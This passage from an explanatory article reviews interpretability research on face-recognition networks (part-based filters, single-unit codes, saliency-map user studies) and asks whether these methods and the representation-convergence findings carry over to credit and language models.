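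A filter that responds near the nose might still carry little information about noses. A better test was to search 300 photographs, two each of 150 people, using only the outputs of the filters for one part of the face. The other photograph of the same person was the top result in 71% of searches with the eye filters, 69% with the nose filters and 58% with the mouth filters.

The new training improved the network's accuracy or left it about the same. With the system set to accept 1% of false matches, a network with ordinary training recognised 74.3% of true matches, or 78.9% if its training also included partly covered faces. The network with the new training recognised 79.3%. A larger network recognised 94.8% with ordinary training and 94.6% with the new training. The new training helped more when people wore glasses or scarves. With the threshold set so that false matches and false rejections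 were equally common, it cut the error rate from 21.6% to 16.2% for the smaller network and from 4.2% to 3.9% for the larger one.

### What one unit encodes, and what 512 encode together

Most face networks have no such training, and their units are much harder to label. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units that form the template of a 101-layer network. They tested random subsets of these units on about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people.

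Accuracy here is the chance that two photographs of the same person score as more similar than two photographs of different people. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Units kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 512 | About 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

It made little difference which units the researchers kept. Units were nearly uncorrelated, so each added its own evidence about identity. Information about gender and head angle was spread more thinly across the units. With all 512 units, a simple linear model classified gender correctly for 91.1% of photographs, and another estimated the angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees. Gender accuracy declined gradually as the researchers removed units, while estimates of the angle were no better than chance with 32 units.

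On average, differences between people accounted for 69.1% of the variation in a unit's activation, gender for 0.45% and viewpoint for 0.2%. The first figure is somewhat inflated because, with only about six photographs per person, differences between people would appear to explain about 16% of the variation even in a unit that responded at random. Even so, a researcher recording from one unit would see a strong response to some people and a weak one to others, and could easily miss that the unit also helps to encode gender and viewpoint.

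The researchers then looked at directions across all 512 units, ranked by how much of the variation each explained. Information about identity lay mainly in the first 150 or so directions, gender mainly between 150 and 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. Because every unit mixed all three, an engineer who wanted to remove information about gender from this network would have to work with directions rather than single units.

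### What other models lack

These studies benefited from four properties of face recognition, most of which other models lack.

| Property of face recognition | General image classifier | Credit model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can align every input | A dog may be side-on, distant or half-hidden, so an average map is a blur | Income is always in the same column, so this property holds | The fifth word does a different job in each sentence |
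| All inputs are one kind of object | A map for birds does not apply to buses | All inputs are applicants, but a rule may apply only to some of them | The text may be a poem, a contract or computer code |
| Everyone can name the parts | Animals have named parts, but smoke and water do not | Columns have names, but combinations of columns may not | No agreed list of parts exists for concepts such as irony |
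| The output compares two images | The output is a label, with no second image to compare | The output is a score, so someone must choose an applicant or an average for comparison | The output is a probability for every possible next piece of text |

The credit model has more of these advantages than the other two. An auditor can change one column for thousands of applicants and average the effects, much as John and colleagues averaged their maps. But columns are often correlated in ways that can mislead, as with the room coefficient for the flats.

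Researchers align a language model's inputs by writing sentences to a fixed pattern. "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" have the same word order, so an engineer can compare activations position by position. The fixed pattern is roughly equivalent to the standard face, but most text does not follow it, and different patterns for the same task can lead to different circuits.

The comparison of two images matters least of the four properties for the methods described here. John and colleagues' gender, age and expression models classify a single photograph, and the maps still worked. For systems that compare two photographs, the researchers covered the same region of both and measured how the similarity changed relative to the threshold.

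### Few tests outside faces

Tests of methods developed for face models on other kinds of model are hard to find. John and colleagues tested theirs on five tasks, all involving faces, and Yin and colleagues used only face datasets. Parde and colleagues suggest that similar mixed codes may be common in the deep layers of image networks, but they studied only one network.

Most of the available evidence concerns transfer in the opposite direction, from objects to faces. John and colleagues say that methods made for objects work badly on faces because the two kinds of picture have different structures. This doesn't show that methods made for faces would work badly on objects, although the same reason applies in both directions.

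Yin and colleagues had to adapt methods designed for objects. One earlier method learned a separate set of filters for each category, which is impractical with tens of thousands of people, each a separate category. Yin's team used one shared set instead. The earlier method also kept only the strongest response in each filter's map, which slightly reduced accuracy. Yin's team kept the 24 strongest of 576 responses and averaged over the map.

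Training filters to match parts works beyond faces, since it was used for animals first. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the idea, reports that filters trained this way matched object parts significantly better than ordinary ones in every comparison. In the follow-up, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), the average score for how well filters matched the parts of six animals ranged from 0.39 to 0.77 out of 1, depending on the network's design. People can name the parts of animals, as they can with faces, so we can learn little from these results about models of loans or language.

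Even within face processing, not all findings carried over from one model to another. John and colleagues' networks had the same design and started from the same weights, but the eye corners mattered most only in the gender model. An engineer who assumed that the recognition model's map also applied to the gender model would have missed the likely influence of make-up.

### Do saliency maps help people judge faces?

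Faces should be a favourable case for saliency maps, because people know the parts of a face and have looked at faces all their lives. Chu, Roy and Andreas tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) by asking 1,058 people recruited online to guess the ages of people in photographs, with double pay for the best performers.

Some participants guessed alone, and others saw a model's prediction. Some of those with a prediction also saw one of three kinds of saliency map:

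- a genuine map, which mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose
- a map from a faulty model, which had learned to use the brightness of the background
- a random map, which marked areas near the edge of the picture whatever the photograph showed

The predictions always came from the same good model, so only the map differed.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
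|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and genuine map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and faulty model's map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI "teammate" called Pat | 8.0 |

The model alone was off by 8.5 years on average. Seeing its predictions made people more accurate, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so it could have missed a smaller benefit, such as the 0.4-year difference between showing the prediction alone and adding the genuine map. Giving the model a name and a picture, which revealed nothing about how it worked, did just as well.

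Even the random maps did not significantly reduce people's trust in the model, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. People rated the genuine maps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the AI had done "a poor job recognizing face or features" but followed its guesses anyway because the ages sounded right.

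Participants said they had looked at the marked wrinkles and other details, but they could not use them to guess ages more accurately. Someone who knows that a wrinkle affected the model's prediction still doesn't know how many years it adds. The factory inspectors who benefited from heatmaps, by contrast, could check the marked spot for themselves.

Words may explain some of a model's judgments about faces better than maps do. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict which emotion a model would assign to each of 28 photographs. Participants saw either no explanation or one of six kinds, including a saliency map, LIME and SHAP. The researchers' own method named the muscle movements in the face, such as "Inner Brow Raised", outlined them on the picture, or did both. Participants understood the model better when they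 saw the names, with or without the outlines.

This method depends on an existing system for coding facial movements, which has no obvious counterpart for loans or ordinary text. It also uses an additional network to detect the movements. That network's list of movements may describe the face correctly without showing which of them led the model to its answer.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

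More may carry over if networks trained on different data end up representing the world in much the same way, because a discovery about one could then apply to many. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. As image models and language models grow, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar, and the paper suggests that both are approaching a shared model of reality.

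Researchers can use captioned photographs to measure how similarly an image model and a language model represent the same things. For each photograph, they list the ten others that the image model represents most similarly. They then list the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption, and count how many belong to photographs on the first list. If two of the ten do, the score for that photograph is 0.2.

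Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates many such measurements. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the larger pair has more chances of a high score by luck. Wider layers also raise scores on some measures. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of photographs and captions to see what scores chance alone would produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. The models still matched on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

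*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether even the agreement about neighbours is very detailed. The original test used only 1,024 pairs. In a collection that small, both models may choose the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because it is the only other car. With millions of pairs, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million pairs, the score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

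The models do share broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, an image model and a language model reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two image models.

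In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Gröger's measure of close neighbours depended only on which items belong together, while the measures of the overall arrangement also depended on numerical distances or similarities. You, Jang and colleagues therefore linked all the items in a collection into a single tree for each model, with the shortest possible total length, and counted how many links two models shared. Larger models generally agreed more on this measure too, even after correction for chance. When the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened and the trend with size flattened.

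These results make transfer between two image models more plausible than transfer from an image model to a language model. But they come from general models rather than face-recognition networks, which are trained to tell people apart, not to place similar scenes together.

They also concern how models arrange their inputs, which is only part of what an engineer needs to know. Two networks could give every input the same neighbours at the same distances while their units had different roles, so labels for single units would not carry over. An engineer might still transfer a direction, such as the one for gender, after working out how the two sets of units correspond.

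Barez and colleagues distinguish the claim that different models carry out similar calculations from the claim that they also represent information in the same way. They find better support for the first claim, because similar attention patterns and circuits recur across models. If only the first is true, detailed findings may depend on the model family and the task. The researchers also note that most comparisons of sparse autoencoder types use the Llama and Gemma families of language models, so nobody has established whether the results hold for others. Applying findings to another company's language model may raise some of the same problems as applying them to a face network.

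### What an engineer could reuse

The procedures are the most promising part to reuse. An engineer can cover part of an input and measure the effect on any model's output, because this requires nothing else from the model. Looking for directions across many units makes sense wherever single units mix several kinds of information. Averaging maps requires more preparation, because someone has to decide which parts of different inputs correspond. Yin and colleagues' training would need the most change to work on text, because it separates filters by where they respond, and a concept has no fixed place in a sentence.

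The findings themselves need checking in each new model. An engineer who reads that eye make-up misled a gender classifier has good reason to look for a similar shortcut in a credit model, but won't know which column to suspect. Any benefit to users needs a separate test, with the people who will use the model and the decisions they have to make.
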